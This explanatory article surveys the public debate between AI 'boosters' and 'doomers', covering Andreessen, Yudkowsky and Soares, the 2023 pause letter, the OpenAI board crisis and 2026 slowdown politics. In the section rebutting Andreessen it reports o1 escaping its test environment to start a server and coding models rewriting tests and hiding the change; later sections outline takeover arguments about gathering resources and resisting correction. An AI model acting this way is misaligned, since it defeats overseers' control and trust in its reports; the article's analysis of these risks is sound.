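# "AI will save us" and "AI will kill us": the two-sided debate over artificial intelligence and what it leaves out

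## What do the "save us" and "kill us" positions claim?

Artificial intelligence (AI) means computer systems that do work which used to take human thought, such as translating a letter, reading an X-ray or writing a program. Journalists and politicians often describe the public argument over it as a contest between two predictions. People who hold the rescue position expect advanced AI to bring benefits so large that it is right to build and adopt it fast. People who hold the extinction position think AI built on the present path will probably kill or disempower humanity, and they conclude that people must stop building it. The press calls people near these two positions "boosters" and "doomers", among other names. Euronews' *Doomers vs boosters* (2026) contrasts Dario Amodei, who runs the AI company Anthropic and warns that AI could wipe out humanity, with Jensen Huang, who runs the chipmaker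 Nvidia and calls that nonsense.

Both camps talk about "AI", a term that covers systems with little in common. A narrow system does one job, such as playing chess, forecasting the weather or predicting the shapes of proteins. A general-purpose model has many uses that its maker did not choose in advance. The same program can draft a contract and explain fractions to a child. Frontier models are the most capable general models at any given time, so the label moves to new products every few months. Superintelligence is a hypothetical AI that outperforms humans at nearly all mental work. A person who passes one judgement on all of these, or wants one rule for all of them, takes a blanket stance.

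As of late 2026, frontier models often finish software tasks that would take a skilled programmer a day or more, and they write most of the code at the leading AI companies. Methods for steering and monitoring these models remain imperfect.

### The rescue position

The best-known statement of the "save us" position is "Why AI Will Save the World", an essay that the investor Marc Andreessen published in June 2023 on the website of his venture capital firm, Andreessen Horowitz. He has a financial stake in AI. TIME reported that his fund backed 18 AI start-ups in 2022 and at least ten more in 2023.

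Andreessen writes that decades of social science show that more intelligent people do better in almost every part of life, from income and health to parenting and getting on with others. He also credits intelligence with producing science, medicine and everything else that separates modern life from subsistence farming, and puts the gain in living standards at about 10,000-fold over 4,000 years. He argues that because AI can now add to human intelligence, it can improve all the things that intelligence improves. *Marc Andreessen’s vision of the digital daemon* (Carrigan, 2024) reproduces his list of promises, which runs from curing all diseases to interstellar travel and includes AI friends whose sympathy helps people bear hardship.

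If the prospects are this good, why are so many people afraid? Andreessen's answer is moral panic. Electric lighting, cars, radio and the internet all set off waves of fear, he argues, and although some technologies did do harm, panic swells a fair concern until nobody can deal with it sensibly. He adds a theory of who spreads the fear, taken from the history of Prohibition in the United States. "Baptists" sincerely want a ban, while "bootleggers" profit from one. In AI the bootleggers are, on his account, companies that hope regulation will shut out competitors, along with researchers whose salaries depend on alarm. (An investor in AI start-ups does not come out of that test untouched either, which is a reason to look at the arguments more than the motives.)

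He calls the fear that AI will decide to kill people a "category error" because, he argues, AI is mathematics and code, is not alive, and has no more goals than a toaster does. He also asks what observation could prove the fear wrong. On the worry that AI will flood society with hateful or false material, he replies that any system for suppressing such output will grow into general censorship.

Andreessen relies on textbook economics for his argument about jobs. He says it is a mistake to assume that there is a fixed amount of work to share out. When machines make goods cheaper to produce, prices fall and buyers spend what they save on other things, which creates work for the people who supply them. Wages also rise, because workers with better tools produce more and employers compete to hire them. Andreessen extends the argument even to an AI that could replace all human labour, but it is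 weaker there. Goods would become cheap, but if machines can also do all the new work, it is not obvious why anyone would pay a person to do it. Andreessen's firm still defends this position. Fortune (2026) reported in May 2026 that another partner, David George, had published a long rebuttal that calls the "AI job apocalypse" a "complete fantasy".

Andreessen is not very worried about inequality, because he thinks the owner of a technology gets richest by selling it to everybody. He accepts one common fear, that AI will help bad people do bad things, but says that existing law already forbids those things and that defenders can use AI too. He thinks the greatest danger is that China will dominate AI and spread its use for controlling populations.

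That ranking leads Andreessen to argue that the West should push AI into its economy and society "as fast and hard as we possibly can". The Decoder's *Will AI save the world?* summarises his plan: big companies and start-ups build AI without government interference, open-source AI (software that anyone may copy and change) spreads without barriers, and no company may use claims of AI risk to win itself a protected market. He does not distinguish between systems that should spread fast and those that should not.

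Most of his argument depends on the premise that people own AI and therefore control it, which he treats as too obvious to need defending. The studies he cites in his opening compare people with other people, who use their intelligence for their own ends. Applying the finding to machines assumes that a machine's intelligence will likewise serve its user's ends. His answers on crime and China also depend on the premise, because neither defensive AI nor winning the race to build AI would help people who couldn't direct it.

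The main reply disputes this premise. Within days the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel published "Contra Marc Andreessen on AI", in which he called the idea that you will completely control any system you build "obviously false" and said a hacker like Andreessen should know it. Two years later Nate Soares, whose book is discussed next, gave an example of what loss of control can look like in an interview with Yascha Mounk, *Nate Soares on Why AI Could Kill Us All*. In 2024 OpenAI tested its model o1, which had been trained mostly on mathematical puzzles, on a hacking exercise in which it had to steal files from several servers. The testers had forgotten to switch one server on, so the task was impossible as set. The model got out of the test environment, started the server, and had it hand over the file as part of starting up.

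This is limited evidence, because the testers had chosen the goal themselves, though not the means. Soares gives another case that goes further, because no one asked for what the models did. Users report that coding models, asked to make a program pass its tests, rewrote the tests, and that after a user objected, a model apologised, did it again and hid the change. Neither case shows that AI will turn on its makers, but together they rebut the toaster comparison, because they show that whether a thing is alive has little bearing on whether it pursues a result its owner did not want.

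Andreessen has shifted a little on how fast he expects AI to change things. In a16z's *Marc Andreessen on AI Winters and Agent Breakthroughs* (2026), he argues that both utopians and doomers expect change to come too quickly, given the messy reality of eight billion people. He still expects most of the impact to lie ahead. In a June 2026 conversation with Navin Girishankar of the think tank CSIS (Andreessen and Girishankar (2026), in *Beyond P(doom)*), he said the big obstacles were regulation, policy choices and infrastructure, more than the technology.

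### The extinction position

Yudkowsky and Soares argue the "kill us" position in *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, a book published in September 2025. They claim that a superintelligence built with anything like present methods would kill every person on Earth. Eliezer Yudkowsky co-founded the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a nonprofit in California, and Soares is its president. MIRI's *The Problem* makes much the same case in a drier style. Kraus (2025) writes in *The Case for AI Doom Rests on Three Unsettled Questions*, a review of their book, that the two men do not fear any system that exists today.

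They first claim that nothing limits AI to human-level ability. Companies are openly trying to exceed that level, and computers that have matched people at a task have usually surpassed them soon after. MIRI gives the example of AlphaGo Zero, a narrow system that in three days went from no knowledge of the board game Go to playing better than any human.

Engineers write ordinary software line by line and can find the line that causes a problem. A modern AI model, however, is a list of billions of numbers, called weights, that determine how it turns an input into an output. AI Frontiers' *Summary of "If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies"* (2025) describes how developers set these weights, which start out random. The model produces an answer, an automatic procedure adjusts each weight according to whether it made the right answer more or less likely, and this repeats billions of times until the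 answers are good. Engineers understand the procedure but not the numbers it produces, which is why the book describes AI as "grown, not crafted".

MIRI says an AI system has a goal if it keeps steering towards one outcome whatever gets in the way, whether or not it has feelings. The chess program Stockfish, for example, steers towards checkmate, and if you block one plan, it switches to another. Companies want AI that can do long, difficult tasks in a world full of surprises. Those tasks call for the same persistence, so MIRI argues that training that rewards success will tend to produce it.

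The next step in the argument is that training selects for behaviour, and many different inner goals can produce the same good behaviour. Yudkowsky and Soares compare this with evolution. Natural selection favoured ancestors who ate energy-rich food, but it left their descendants with a liking for sweetness, and people later used chemistry to invent sucralose, which tastes sweet but provides no energy. Similarly, a model that learned to please people in training might, with more power over its surroundings, satisfy whatever goal it actually learned in a way far removed from human welfare.

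The argument continues that a capable system with the wrong goal could cause a catastrophe without malice. Almost any goal is easier to reach with more resources, and harder to reach if someone switches the system off or changes its goal. So the system has a reason to gather resources and resist correction. Humans need the same land, energy and matter. The book compares this to the way people clear orangutans' forests even though they mostly like orangutans.

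MIRI also argues that the machine would win. As a lower bound on its abilities, MIRI imagines a small nation of brilliant scientists who think 10,000 times as fast as ordinary people and never stop. They would do about 200 years of thinking a week. MIRI grants that experiments would not speed up as much, but expects such minds to find ways to need fewer of them. Yudkowsky and Soares do not claim to know how the defeat would happen. They distinguish "hard calls", such as predicting which moves Stockfish will make against you, from "easy calls", such as predicting that you will lose.

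If this argument is right, it doesn't matter who builds superintelligence. MIRI calls for a worldwide ban on developing it, with tight control over the specialised chips that training requires. As a first step, MIRI proposes an "off switch", which means the tracking, legal powers and chain of command needed to shut down frontier projects. The book's online resources mention a draft treaty that MIRI's governance researchers helped to write, and *Will AI Kill Us All?* (Bateman and Soares, 2025) discusses how the United States, China and other countries could stop together. MIRI's research leaders put the chance of extinction at "upward of 90%" unless there is a strong policy response soon.

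Even if much of this is true, the conclusion could still be false, because developers who keep growing systems with the wrong goals might find the faults and learn to fix them while the systems are too weak to do much damage. The case for near-certain death therefore needs the further premise that practice on weak systems does not carry over to strong ones. MIRI defends this premise by arguing that you can't learn whether someone will abuse great power by giving them power in a board game while they know you are watching. An AI too weak to take over is in the same position as that player, so developers get only one real test, with the first AI that is able to take over.

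Kraus, who makes the main reply, writes that Yudkowsky and Soares do not explain why they expect such a clean break between AI weak enough to study and AI strong enough to be fatal. If progress comes in small steps, each generation of models can help make the next one safe, and the step from "tested" to "untested" is never very large. He also doubts the comparison with evolution, because no engineer could pause evolution to test awkward cases. His other objections concern AI's power more than its goals. He argues that better security at companies and biology laboratories would close many of the routes to takeover, and that cheap AI monitors could read everything a stronger system writes. Another review, The Argument's *If someone builds it, will everyone die?*, grants that a superintelligence could probably kill us but faults the book for not stating or defending some of the premises it needs.

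The disagreement over the clean break is a factual one about how AI will progress, and the evidence so far is indirect. Andreessen complains that nobody can test the extinction forecast, and he is partly right, since MIRI itself says that the decisive test can happen only once. But a forecast that is hard to test can still be true, and being unable to test whether AI is safe is a reason for caution. Kraus finds the book's confidence premature (Yudkowsky once told a journalist that he had a 99.5% chance of being killed by AI) but also thinks that even a small chance of extinction is arguably too high.

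### Forecast, evaluation and policy

"AI will save us" is worded as a prediction, but people also use it to say that the result would be good and that everyone should hurry up. They use "AI will kill us" to say that the result would be bad and that everyone should slow down. Each slogan combines answers to three separate questions: what will happen (a forecast), whether that would be good (an evaluation), and what anyone should do about it (a policy). Answering one does not settle the others.

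Andreessen and MIRI disagree almost entirely about what will happen, not about what they want. Neither wants humanity to die out, and MIRI even thinks safe superintelligence is possible in principle, some generations from now. They disagree about whether the makers of a very capable machine can direct it, and if either side changed its mind about that, most of its policy would have to change too. Yglesias (2024), in *What the AI debate is really about*, finds that less famous participants also disagree mainly about forecasts. He argues that most so-called optimists do not believe superintelligence is coming and have the same opinions about AI that they have about social media or cryptocurrency. He acknowledges that a handful of people sincerely look forward to machines replacing humanity. Their forecast is almost the same as that of the extinction position, but they welcome the outcome.

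People who agree on a forecast can also disagree on policy. MIRI quotes Geoffrey Hinton, one of the most cited scientists in the field, as saying that he would tell governments there is a 10% chance of AI wiping out humanity within 20 years, though he has also put the risk above 50%. Two officials could both accept the 10% figure and want opposite policies because they disagree about what governments would do. One multiplies it by the 8.3 billion people alive, gets 830 million deaths on average, and wants an immediate ban. The other finds that number just as appalling but thinks that other countries would ignore a ban and that their laboratories would be less careful, so he wants the most careful companies at home to stay ahead, with public money if necessary. Amodei and Soares hold roughly these positions. Both warn of extinction, but Amodei runs a company that builds frontier models and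 Soares wants such companies stopped, although they may well estimate the risk differently.

The reverse also happens. Jack Shanahan, a retired lieutenant general and the first director of the US Defense Department's Joint AI Center, wrote an endorsement for the book by Yudkowsky and Soares. In it, he doubts that AI is on course to cause extinction, but he thinks their proposals for global guardrails "deserve serious consideration".

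Once these questions are separated, "middle ground" can mean three things. It can be a middling forecast, such as Hinton's 10%, a judgement that AI does both real good and real harm, or a policy that is strict with some systems and relaxed about others. People confuse these without noticing, and then take a reasonable tone about one as a sign of moderation on all three. The official who wants a ban tomorrow has a middling forecast, but her policy is not moderate. Someone else could be certain that superintelligence would kill everyone and still see no reason to restrict a program that predicts the shapes of proteins.

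## How did the debate come to be told as a fight between two sides?

News stories about a contest between AI "boosters" and "doomers" are only a few years old. In the spring of 2023, the loudest public quarrel about AI was between two groups that both worried about it and wanted to restrain the companies that build it. By the end of that year, reporters were describing a fight between people who wanted AI to slow down and people who wanted it to speed up.

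### The pause letter

The quarrel broke out over *Pause Giant AI Experiments*, an open letter dated 22 March 2023 from the Future of Life Institute (FLI), a think tank that works on large-scale risks from new technology. FLI asked all AI laboratories to stop training systems more powerful than GPT-4 for at least six months. OpenAI had released GPT-4, then its best model, about a week earlier. If the laboratories would not agree quickly, FLI wanted governments to impose a moratorium. More than 31,000 people eventually signed, including Elon Musk.

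FLI wrote that it did not want a pause on AI development in general, and it looked forward to a long "AI summer" in which people would enjoy the systems they already had. It asked whether people should let machines fill their information channels with propaganda, automate away all the jobs, build nonhuman minds that might replace them, or risk losing control of civilisation. Only the last two of these concerns are about runaway machines. FLI also called for watermarks on synthetic media, outside audits and legal liability for harm.

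Some of the letter's sharpest critics were researchers it had cited. Emily Bender, Timnit Gebru, Angelina McMillan-Major and Margaret Mitchell had written "On the Dangers of Stochastic Parrots", a 2021 paper about the harms of large language models, the kind of system behind ChatGPT. On 31 March the four published a reply, which Axbom (2023) quotes at length. They called it dangerous to be distracted by "a fantasized AI-enabled utopia or apocalypse". They argued that talk of powerful digital minds leads people to trust a chatbot's output too much and shifts blame from the builders to the machine. In another passage, quoted in Fox Business' *Tech experts slam letter calling for AI pause that cited their research*, they agreed with several of FLI's recommendations, including the watermarks, but thought that fearmongering and hype overshadowed them.

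The four rejected both sides in a single sentence, but the press mostly reported a quarrel with FLI. In Reuters' *AI experts disown Musk-backed campaign citing their research*, Mitchell called ignoring active harms "a privilege that some of us don't have". Shiri Dori-Hacohen, another researcher whom FLI had cited, made a point that doesn't fit neatly on either side. She told Reuters that AI does not need human-level intelligence to make nuclear war or climate change more dangerous, because people already use it in ways that could influence decisions about both.

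FLI replied the same day in its *FAQs about FLI's Open Letter Calling for a Pause* (2023) that present harms such as discrimination and misinformation were also deeply concerning, and that the two sets of problems were "not mutually exclusive". This did not satisfy critics who thought the two were competing for limited attention. Sarah Myers West of the AI Now Institute, a nonprofit that studies how AI affects society, argued in *Elon Musk and several other technologists call for a pause* that a focus on hypothetical risks distracts from the regulation people need now. She may have been right, but her claim depends on how legislators and journalists spend their time, which neither side offered a measurement of during the exchange.

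FLI's critics objected to its phrase "human-competitive intelligence" as hype. That objection is much weaker now that frontier models often finish work that would take a skilled programmer a day. The critics' point about blame holds up better, since a company is responsible for its product however impressive it is.

Part of the quarrel was about who got to speak. Free Press' *Digital-Justice and Human-Rights Experts from Across the Globe Raise Concerns* (2023) describes a May 2023 letter from 16 women and nonbinary experts, many of them from the Global South. They objected that reporters relied on wealthy white men from North America and Western Europe to explain the dangers of AI, and pointed to a run of profiles of Geoffrey Hinton. They wrote that people in their own communities had already experienced discrimination and surveillance through AI.

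### "AI ethics" against "AI safety"

The press and the researchers themselves had names for these camps. "AI ethics" meant the people who worked on present harms, and "AI safety" or "AI alignment" meant the people who worried about losing control of powerful systems. The fullest account of the split comes from Bristow, Thorburn and Acosta-Navas (2024), in *Views on AI aren't binary — they're plural*. They set out the stereotype of each camp in order to take it apart:

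| | The "ethics" stereotype | The "safety" stereotype |
|---|---|---|
| Main worry | Bias, inequality, mistreated workers, damage to the environment | Human extinction caused by an AI with the wrong goals |
| Root of the problem | Prejudice and unequal power in society | The technical difficulty of controlling a capable machine |
| Excitement about recent AI | Unjustified | Justified |
| Developers' freedom to choose | Large, so they bear the blame | Limited by rivalry between companies and countries |
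| Effective altruism and longtermism | Rejects them | Takes its motives from them |

Effective altruists try to do the most good with the resources they have. Longtermists hold, roughly, that a person alive in the far future matters as much as one alive today.

Ethics researchers complained that safety researchers were a narrow group of well-off, highly educated white men who put made-up probabilities on disasters and drew money away from people whom algorithms were already hurting. Some ethics researchers had lost jobs for raising such harms. Safety researchers complained that the other camp met their arguments with insults, and that dismissing language models as "spicy autocorrect" avoided the question of what the models might become. Some safety researchers felt that working only on today's harms was futile when a much larger disaster might be coming.

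Bristow and colleagues think some of the disagreement is real. Most of it comes from different forecasts. Safety researchers generally expect that, if progress continues, someone will eventually be able to build autonomous systems that people can't control, while ethics researchers put the chance near zero for the foreseeable future. The urgency of the problem and the funding it deserves depend largely on which forecast is right. The camps also differ in values. Suppose a welfare office uses a faulty program that wrongly cuts off several thousand poor families. A researcher who adds up everyone's interests, including those of future generations, will consider this harm small compared with even a 1% chance of extinction, but one who gives priority to the people who are already worst off will consider it one of the most important problems.

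They also found that the two camps agree on a lot. Both blame competition between companies and a lack of accountability, think technology companies usually don't take responsibility seriously, and support many of the same laws. Both also fear that design mistakes made now will be hard to undo. The labels "near-term" and "long-term" are misleading too, because bias will be around for decades, while a loss of control might come within ten years.

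This description of a quarrel can't show how many researchers fit either stereotype. Bristow and colleagues drew heavily on press articles, blogs and social media, and they withheld some references because the subject was so sensitive. But there is other evidence that people could share the concerns of both camps. In June 2023 more than 150 researchers and policy specialists, including former White House science adviser Alondra Nelson, signed a statement about the current harms of AI. According to VentureBeat's *Former White House advisors and tech researchers co-sign new statement*, Nelson wrote when she shared it that her working group thought present harms and uncertain future risks both needed urgent attention.

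Nobody in this argument held that AI would save us. A legislator who listened carefully to both camps would have come away with more rules to consider, not with the idea that she had to choose between adopting AI and banning it.

### One sentence about extinction

On 30 May 2023 the Center for AI Safety, a nonprofit in San Francisco, published a one-sentence statement that reducing the risk of extinction from AI should be a global priority, alongside pandemics and nuclear war. The center's *AI Extinction Statement Press Release* (2023) lists the best-known signatories, including Hinton and Yoshua Bengio, the two most cited computer scientists, and the heads of OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic. Meta's leaders did not sign.

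The statement was short and proposed no policy, so people who agreed on little else could sign it. Sam Altman could sign it while continuing to build AI at OpenAI, and so could someone who wanted OpenAI closed. The March letter had raised propaganda and jobs alongside extinction, but the new statement mentioned only extinction as a risk from AI. Dan Hendrycks, the center's director, mentioned misinformation and malicious use in the press release, but people were more likely to quote the sentence about extinction.

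In March FLI had asked AI companies to stop, but two months later their chief executives signed the statement and became the public face of the warning. Their signatures also made it easier for critics to treat fear of extinction as a kind of advertising. Tech Policy Press' *Artificial intelligence and the ever receding horizon of the future* complains that headlines about the statement kept people's eyes on the horizon "instead of on the messy present".

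The opposite view appeared within days, when Andreessen published "Why AI Will Save the World" in the first week of June. Later that month, the audience at the Munk Debate in Toronto voted on whether AI poses an existential threat. But the two-sided account was not yet the dominant one. In late September 2023, the security expert Bruce Schneier and the data scientist Nathan Sanders described three factions, which they called doomsayers, reformers and warriors, in a New York Times essay that also appears on Schneier on Security as *AI Risks*. The warriors argued from national security and rivalry with China. The reformers were the ethics camp, and Schneier and Sanders, who largely agreed with them, named them as the doomsayers' most prominent opponents. The essay did not include a faction for people who wanted faster AI development for its own sake.

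### The OpenAI board crisis

On Friday 17 November 2023, the board of the nonprofit that controlled OpenAI dismissed Sam Altman as chief executive, saying he had not been "consistently candid" with it. Investors protested, more than 500 employees threatened to follow him to Microsoft, and by the following Tuesday he had his job back.

The directors explained almost nothing else, so reporters had to look for a cause. Axios' *The culture clash behind OpenAI's CEO firing* (2023), published the day after the dismissal, says that nobody yet knew the full story but traces the conflict to Altman's haste to sell the technology. Goudarzi (2023), in *A tale of two camps*, quotes The Atlantic's description of a power struggle between the company's "two ideological extremes". The Economist's *Sam Altman drama points to a deeper split in the tech world* calls the sides "doomers" and "boomers". It links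 the boomers to "effective accelerationism", a movement whose followers want faster AI development, and describes Andreessen as their leader.

Later evidence does not support this explanation. OpenAI's new board hired the law firm WilmerHale, whose lawyers interviewed dozens of people and reviewed more than 30,000 documents. According to the summary OpenAI published in March 2024, they found that the old board dismissed Altman because it had stopped trusting him, not because of concerns about product safety or the pace of development.

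OpenAI's summary deserves some suspicion because the company paid for the review, and especially because the summary suits its chief executive, Sam Altman. But two people who had helped to remove him gave much the same account in 2026, when Musk's lawsuit against OpenAI came to trial. *Sam Altman defends himself as a 'honest and trustworthy businessperson'* (Ortutay and O'Brien, 2026) reports that Helen Toner, a former director, described a pattern of behaviour that concerned his honesty and resistance to oversight. Ilya Sutskever, OpenAI's former chief scientist, confirmed he had written a memo accusing Altman of a "consistent pattern of lying".

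The worry about safety was real. The directors had to make sure that OpenAI's technology benefited humanity, which was hard to do if they did not believe what the chief executive told them. But their loss of trust in him was not a vote between two philosophies. Much in The Economist's own article does not fit its two-sided account. Altman seemed to sympathise with both groups. Companies were also split by commercial position, with early leaders more inclined to ask for strict rules than firms trying to catch up. Meta and Apple belonged to neither camp.

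### Who dropped out of the story

When people began to describe the debate as "doomers against accelerationists" instead of "ethics against safety", its subject changed from which harms to deal with first to how fast AI should develop. The first question has many possible answers, but people tend to answer the second with either "faster" or "slower". Someone might want the police to stop using face recognition and also be delighted that biologists can predict the shapes of proteins. She had a clear position in the old argument, but in the new one she has to be either for AI or against it.

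The two-sided story left out ethics researchers more than any other group. A column in Prospect, written soon after the crisis, describes the OpenAI story as doomers against accelerationists, then discusses problems that both sides had overlooked, such as biased programs that help to decide criminal sentences or welfare claims. It also cites an analysis by the Washington Post and the Allen Institute for AI of text from 15 million websites used to train models, which found that the material came disproportionately from American and British sources. Neither doomers nor accelerationists have any special reason to care about this imbalance, although it affects the answers a student in Lagos or Lahore gets when she asks a chatbot about her own country's history.

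Andreessen helped merge the two groups worried about AI. In his "Techno-Optimist Manifesto" of October 2023, which the Prospect column quotes, he lists "tech ethics", "trust and safety" and "risk management" together among the ideas he condemns. His grouping put Gebru and Yudkowsky on the same side, though they did not see themselves as allies.

The older split persisted among researchers. In September 2024, Bristow and colleagues still thought it affected who could trust and work with whom. In a short version of their paper, *Views on AI Aren't Binary — They're Plural (Extended Abstract)*, they add that the same lessons apply to the conflict between accelerationists and people who favour caution. In May 2026, Bender was still telling reporters that AI companies make unsubstantiated claims of power, according to Tech Policy Lab's *AI companies distracting with fear-mongering, Faculty Associate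 says* (2026).

### Nuclear power, an earlier case

The Center for AI Safety compared the alarm over AI with early discussions of atomic energy, and the press coverage is comparable too. In *Media Discourse and Public Opinion on Nuclear Power* (1989), the sociologists William Gamson and Andre Modigliani examined coverage of nuclear power in American television news, news magazines, cartoons and opinion columns from 1945 until after the Chernobyl accident of 1986. They looked for what they called packages, each made up of a central idea about an issue and the images and catchphrases that go with it.

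In the "progress" package, nuclear power is the next step in technological development and its opponents are afraid of change. This view was so dominant in the 1960s that the press paid little attention when a reactor near Detroit partly melted down in 1966. In the "runaway" package, which became prominent later, people have released a technology they can no longer control. These two packages could also summarize the rescue and extinction positions on AI, but Gamson and Modigliani found others. In "public accountability", the problem is companies that put profit before safety and officials who let them. "Stochastic Parrots" makes a similar argument about AI. In the "devil's bargain", the benefits are real but lead to terrible harm later.

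The comparison with nuclear power has limits. The story of nuclear progress went almost unchallenged for two decades, while FLI's warning about AI came four months after ChatGPT. A nuclear power station also makes electricity, whereas AI has no single product that could settle the argument. If journalists needed more than two stories to cover nuclear power, they probably need more than two for AI as well.

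### The sides in 2026

After 2023 the mood swung towards opportunity. In a January 2026 essay, Amodei complained that people were now ignoring many of the threats, although he thought the world was considerably closer to real danger than in 2023. He wrote that "doomerism" had peaked in 2023 and 2024, often in language that reminded him of religion or science fiction (SiliconANGLE, 2026). FLI, meanwhile, had hardened its demand. In autumn 2025 it called for a ban on developing superintelligence until scientists broadly agree that it can be done safely and the public strongly supports it. More than 134,000 people have signed the call.

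Around 12 September 2026 Amodei proposed a coordinated slowdown to give safety research time to catch up. Hürriyet Daily News' *AI slowdown push faces political and competitive hurdles* reports that Altman, Musk and Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind backed him. Under the proposal described in ABC News' *Divisions emerge in the tech industry* (2026), leading companies would let independent evaluators work inside them with desks, badges and company laptops. Governments of democratic countries would help the companies coordinate, then try to bring in authoritarian governments, including China's. Altman said that "pacing" did not mean stopping and that progress would still be rapid. Mark Zuckerberg of Meta opposed a coordinated slowdown.

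President Donald Trump rejected the idea of an AI slowdown on 13 September, during a visit to his golf resort in Ireland. He blamed "negative forces" for raising concerns about "things that won't happen". Stanciuc (2026), in *Trump rejects AI slowdown days after CEOs called for it*, reports that he reasoned that whoever wins with AI wins, and that he had China in mind as the rival. Garekar (2026), in *Why Trump will not yield to an AI slowdown*, adds that Trump and his allies regard the executives' concerns as overblown or self-serving, which echoes Andreessen's earlier charge about bootleggers.

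The positions had moved since 2023, although the story looks similar, with more powerful actors. The cautious side now included the men with the most to gain from selling AI. They were still far from the extinction position, since MIRI wants frontier development to stop and Altman wanted it to go somewhat more slowly than it could. The argument did not follow party lines among voters either. Ortutay and Sanders (2026), in *Most Americans think artificial intelligence is developing too fast*, found that Republicans and Democrats largely agreed that the government should keep AI under human control.

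The demand for a complete halt came from others. Senator Bernie Sanders and Representative Greg Casar had introduced a bill in September to outlaw superintelligence, and on 12 November a group of nonprofits sued in San Francisco to block further development of the most advanced models. Claims Journal described the case in *OpenAI, Google, Anthropic Hit With Lawsuit Seeking Halt to Frontier AI Development* (2026). The plaintiffs, who include the consumer-rights group Public Citizen, rely on California's laws against unfair business practices. The ethics camp had wanted regulators to use laws like these against products already on sale. The plaintiffs use them to address the safety camp's fear, and they cite company leaders' own warnings that AI could threaten humanity. The defendants are Amodei's Anthropic and Zuckerberg's Meta, along with OpenAI, Google and SpaceX's AI division.

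## What pushes opinion about AI towards two poles?

The two-sided account of AI has outlasted the disputes that produced it, even though many people fit neither side. One reason may be the way people judge any complicated subject, and news coverage, money and party loyalty can each strengthen the effect. Researchers developed several of these explanations by studying other subjects, such as nuclear power and food preservatives, and some fit AI better than others.

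### Counting reports instead of weighing them

People who follow the news about AI get evidence of very uneven strength. In one week they might read that a chatbot saves office workers a few minutes a day, that a lawyer cited court cases a chatbot had invented, and that police arrested the wrong man because of a face-recognition program. To form one opinion of AI, they have to combine these reports, and it would be sensible to give the serious ones more weight.

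In studies with 1,851 participants, Fisher and Keil (2018), in *The Binary Bias*, found that people tend to sort graded evidence crudely into two bins, for and against, and compare the totals. The Association for Psychological Science's *Binary Bias Distorts How We Integrate Information* describes an experiment in which 605 people each read 17 claims about a topic such as a new medicine's effect on hunger. One claim might be that the medicine made hunger twice as likely, and another that it made hunger four times less likely. The participants then chose a rating to sum up the evidence. Their ratings followed an "imbalance score" that Fisher and Keil calculated by subtracting the number of negative claims from the number of positive ones, counting strong and weak claims the same. The first claim they read also influenced their ratings.

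The same thing happened when people looked at bar charts, compared menu prices or judged which factories gave off more carbon dioxide.

Suppose a man reads nine reports about AI in a month, six about small time savings and three about wrongful arrests. Subtracting the negative reports from the positive ones gives an imbalance score of plus three, so he comes away with a good impression, although most people would not accept three wrongful arrests in exchange for six small time savings.

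This bias doesn't produce extreme opinions by itself. It leads people to sort evidence into two groups, but a reader who sees five good reports and five bad ones can still end up neutral. She will drift towards a pole only if she sees more reports of one kind, which depends on where she gets her news. The bias also doesn't obviously help the extinction position, which rests on the size of one possible harm. A person who counts reports will give that harm no more weight than a complaint about a rude chatbot. Fisher and Keil took their examples from medicine, restaurants and factories, so applying their findings to AI is an extrapolation.

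### One feeling about the whole of AI

Finucane, Alhakami and colleagues (2000) proposed in *The Affect Heuristic in Judgments of Risks and Benefits* that people often judge a technology by their general like or dislike of it, because that is much easier than listing its pros and cons. They called this mental short cut the "affect heuristic", because psychologists call such feelings affect. People who like a technology will tend to rate its benefits high and its risks low, and people who dislike it will do the reverse.

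In the world, risk and benefit probably rise together, because people usually ban dangerous things that do them no good. But when researchers ask people to rate both, they tend to rate the things they consider riskier as less beneficial. People see smoking as high in risk and low in benefit, and vaccines as the opposite.

Another possible explanation is that people carefully work out the net value of a thing and then report it whether they are asked about risk or benefit. To test this, Finucane and colleagues asked 54 psychology students in Western Australia to rate 23 items, from bicycles to nuclear power plants, once for risk and once for benefit. About half could take as long as they liked, while the others had 5.2 seconds for each item, with a countdown on the screen. Time pressure should weaken the inverse link between perceived risk and benefit if the link comes from careful thought,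 and strengthen it if it comes from a quick feeling.

The students' risk and benefit ratings were more strongly opposed under time pressure. The correlation between the two ratings for each item, on a scale where 0 means no relation and −1 means perfectly opposed, averaged −0.12 without time pressure and −0.37 with it. For alcoholic drinks, it went from 0.07 to −0.71. The result was less clear when the correlation was calculated for each student across all the items. That average went from −0.33 to −0.45, a difference on the edge of statistical significance.

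Their second experiment gives better evidence about cause. Just over 200 students at the University of Oregon read short passages about nuclear power, natural gas and food preservatives. Each passage dealt only with risk or only with benefit. One told students that nuclear power had a good safety record. After reading it, their average rating of nuclear power's risk fell from 7.48 to 6.61 on a ten-point scale. Their rating of its benefits, which the passage had not mentioned, rose from 5.25 to 6.02.

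Only half of the attempts shifted the rating they were meant to shift. In 45% of those successful cases the other rating moved as predicted, and in 23% it moved in the opposite direction. *Risky Therefore Not Beneficial*, a replication in two larger studies, mostly confirms the original result, except that learning a technology had few benefits did not make people think it riskier. If people judge AI the same way, frightening news would make it seem less useful to them, but a disappointing chatbot would not make them more afraid. The replication also found that the link between perceived risk and benefit can depend on a passing mood unrelated to the technology.

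In *Mapping Public Perception of Artificial Intelligence*, a survey from RWTH Aachen University in Germany, Brauner (2024) asked people to rate 71 statements about what AI might do in future, on subjects such as driving, medicine, art and war. They rated how likely, risky and beneficial each one was, and how good or bad it was overall. Perceived risk and benefit together explained 96.4% of the variation in the overall ratings, with a weight of 0.710 for benefit and −0.504 for risk.

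From these figures one can estimate the correlation *r* between risk and benefit. If the weights are standardised, as the symbol Brauner uses for them normally indicates, and the other ratings add nothing, then:

0.964 = (−0.504)² + 0.710² + 2 × (−0.504) × 0.710 × *r*

This gives *r* ≈ −0.29. Finucane and colleagues, comparing average ratings across their 23 items, found −0.75 even among the students who were not in a hurry, and still −0.62 after removing cigarettes and solar power, the two most extreme items. The surveys differ too much for an exact comparison, but Brauner's figures suggest that the link is modest and that people did not simply apply one feeling to all 71 possible uses of AI.

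Brauner also found no significant relation between how good people thought a development would be and how likely they thought it was. The slogans "AI will save us" and "AI will kill us", by contrast, each combine a forecast with an evaluation.

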